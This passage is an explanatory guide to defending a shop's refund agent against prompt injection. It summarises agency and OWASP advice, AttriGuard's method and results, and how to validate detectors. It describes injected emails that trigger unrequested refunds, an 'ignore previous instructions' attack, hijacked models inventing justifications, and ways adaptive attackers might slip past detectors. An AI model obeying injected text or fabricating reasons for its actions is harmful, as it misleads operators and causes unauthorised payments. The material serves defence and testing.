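The most detailed official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and four agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval before any high-impact or hard-to-reverse action. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

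The original refund gate doesn't fit this last point well. The developer chose the 90% threshold, but the agent produced the number that determined whether an employee saw the refund. The asymmetric rule fits better because the agent can add a review but can't remove one.

The agencies never list a model's stated confidence as a control. They come closest when they recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person in uncertain scenarios, but they don't explain how to measure uncertainty. They also suggest trust scores for agents, which the operator lowers after anomalous behaviour. Both recommendations treat doubt as a reason for more caution. In one of their invented scenarios, which resembles the shop, a customer-support agent keeps using permissions that the application checked only at start-up, and an attacker who has compromised one component reaches the agents that handle billing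 and refunds.

David C's advice for the NCSC is mostly about design. He argues that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He therefore prioritizes safeguards outside the model over filters for malicious text. He also suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model, and recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. He doesn't discuss human approval or model confidence.

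In OWASP's announcement of its new list (2026), project founder Steve Wilson similarly advises developers to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the vendor Superblocks, the list's remedies for prompt injection are separating untrusted input, limiting access to tools, and having a person approve consequential actions.

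Where OWASP does mention confidence, it treats it as something to hide. *Input threats*, part of a separate OWASP guide to AI security, lists obscuring confidence as a control because many attacks rely on detailed output. Another vendor, Respan, reports that the 2026 list includes log-probabilities as a channel through which confidential data can leak. NIST's suggestion that providers withhold token probabilities has a similar purpose.

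### Testing what caused an action

Even with a spending limit, an injected email could trigger an £80 refund that nobody requested. The shop could look for such cases by testing whether the email caused the agent's action, instead of asking the agent how sure it is. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with any model, including commercial ones that return only text. The paper advises against asking the agent to explain itself, because a hijacked model can invent a justification.

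Their method compares two probabilities. If $p(c)$ is the chance that the agent makes tool call $c$ after reading the untrusted text, and $p_0(c)$ is the chance when that text can supply facts but can't direct the agent, the control effect is

$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p_0(c).$$

Suppose the agent has a 90% probability of paying a stranger after reading an injected email and a 5% probability after reading a neutral version. The control effect is 2.9. It is only 0.05 for an ordinary order lookup whose probability falls from 95% to 90%. A confidence gate would be given the 90% and 95% figures, which offer little basis for treating the two calls differently.

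Since most commercial services don't return these probabilities, AttriGuard checks whether the call survives a second run:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the application holds it.
2. Another model rewrites the untrusted text. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send the report.
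3. The agent repeats the step with the rewritten text. Its earlier actions stay the same, so that small differences in planning don't build up.
4. If the second run produces the same call, the application carries it out. If it uses the same tool with different inputs, a model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.
5. If the call doesn't survive, the application blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

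He and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with four models and report that none of the fixed attacks succeeded. They then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The table shows attack success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash when defended by AttriGuard or by one of three detectors that had done well against fixed attacks.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
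|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |

With 500 attempts, the attacker beat MELON in 90% of cases but did no better against AttriGuard. On Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive attacks succeeded against AttriGuard 9.8% of the time.

These are strong results, but 6.6% is only 4 cases out of 61, and all the successful attacks had the same goal of making the agent visit a particular website. Looking something up can be a reasonable part of many tasks, so the attacker could drop the command and merely mention that the site had more information. As with entropy, plausible information like this is harder to detect than an instruction. An attacker who chose only goals that resembled the user's task might succeed much more often.

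AttriGuard also suits the refund agent poorly because it assumes a trusted user whose task is separate from the untrusted text. At the shop, the customer's email is both the request and the likely source of an attack. The AttriGuard paper excludes cases in which the user lets untrusted text fully determine the action, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". An agent told to do whatever a customer requests by email would fall under that exclusion. The check would work better if the shop gave the agent a narrower task, such as deciding whether one order qualifies for a refund, and treated the email as evidence.

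The second run roughly tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 on Llama, and doubled the number of tokens on Llama. CaMeL, a stricter design that plans the agent's actions before reading any untrusted text, also stopped every fixed attack. But it took 165 seconds on Gemini, and the agent completed only 38% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 67% under AttriGuard.

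AttriGuard also blocks some legitimate calls, especially in long tasks, where every step has to pass. Llama completed roughly 20% fewer travel bookings with it. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. The same asymmetric rule applies here, so a call that fails the test should be reviewed, but passing should not give it any additional access.

### Validating a signal

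Published results are a poor guide to how well a signal will work in a particular application. After reviewing 272 papers in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2026), Hong, Wu and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate depends on the model, the settings, the sample of prompts and the judge, as well as on the attack itself. In their own tests, an automated judge could label the same output differently depending on how they described the forbidden behaviour to it.

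The shop should therefore start by collecting a few thousand of its own recent emails that employees have confirmed as honest, including the odd ones about stolen cards and hazardous batteries. Employees should also check a random sample of the refunds that the gate released, because otherwise the shop will learn only about the ones it held.

Next, the shop fixes the false-alarm rate. If it handles 1,000 honest requests a day and has time for 20 extra reviews, it can afford a rate of 2%. With 5,000 honest emails in the sample, the threshold is the score that flags the 100 most suspicious. For a true rate $f$ and $n$ honest emails, the standard error of the measured rate is

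$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{5000}} \approx 0.002,$$

so the true rate is probably between 1.6% and 2.4%. With only 100 emails, the same calculation gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, too large to be much use.

The shop then measures how many attacks the signal catches at that threshold. A signal that catches 2% of them is no better than flagging emails at random. The attacks must work on the agent without the gate, or attacks that the model would have resisted anyway will count as the gate's successes. In He and colleagues' tests, an attack that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions succeeded 1.5% of the time against unprotected Gemini and 1.1% of the time with a detector called DataSentinel. Text that posed as a message from the user succeeded 33% of the time without the detector and 26% with it. A developer who tried only the first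 attack might have seen the 1.1% success rate and thought the detector was nearly perfect.

The developer should keep some kinds of attack out of the data used to train the detector or choose the threshold, because a detector can miss kinds that were not in that data, as Candogan and colleagues' classifier did. The test should also include enough attacks, because a signal that catches all 30 attacks in a test could still miss almost 10% of attacks like them, by the same bound that Shen uses for errors.

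In the next test, which is adaptive, someone who knows how the gate works should make many attempts to get past it, with feedback after each one. For a confidence gate, they should try both to raise the score on bad refunds and to lower it on good ones. The program that judges success should inspect the simulated accounts, as AgentDojo does.

None of these results can be relied on after the model changes, so the shop should keep its test emails and attacks and rerun them after every update to the model, the instructions or the threshold. Kim and Kang found that even rewording a prompt can shift the scores enough to make an old threshold useless. AttriGuard also needs retesting, because its rewriting step depends on a second model that its provider may update. Between updates, the shop can monitor the share of emails that the gate flags. A jump from 2% to 6% is a reason to investigate, but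 a steady 2% doesn't show that the gate still catches attacks, because honest emails produce nearly all of the alarms.
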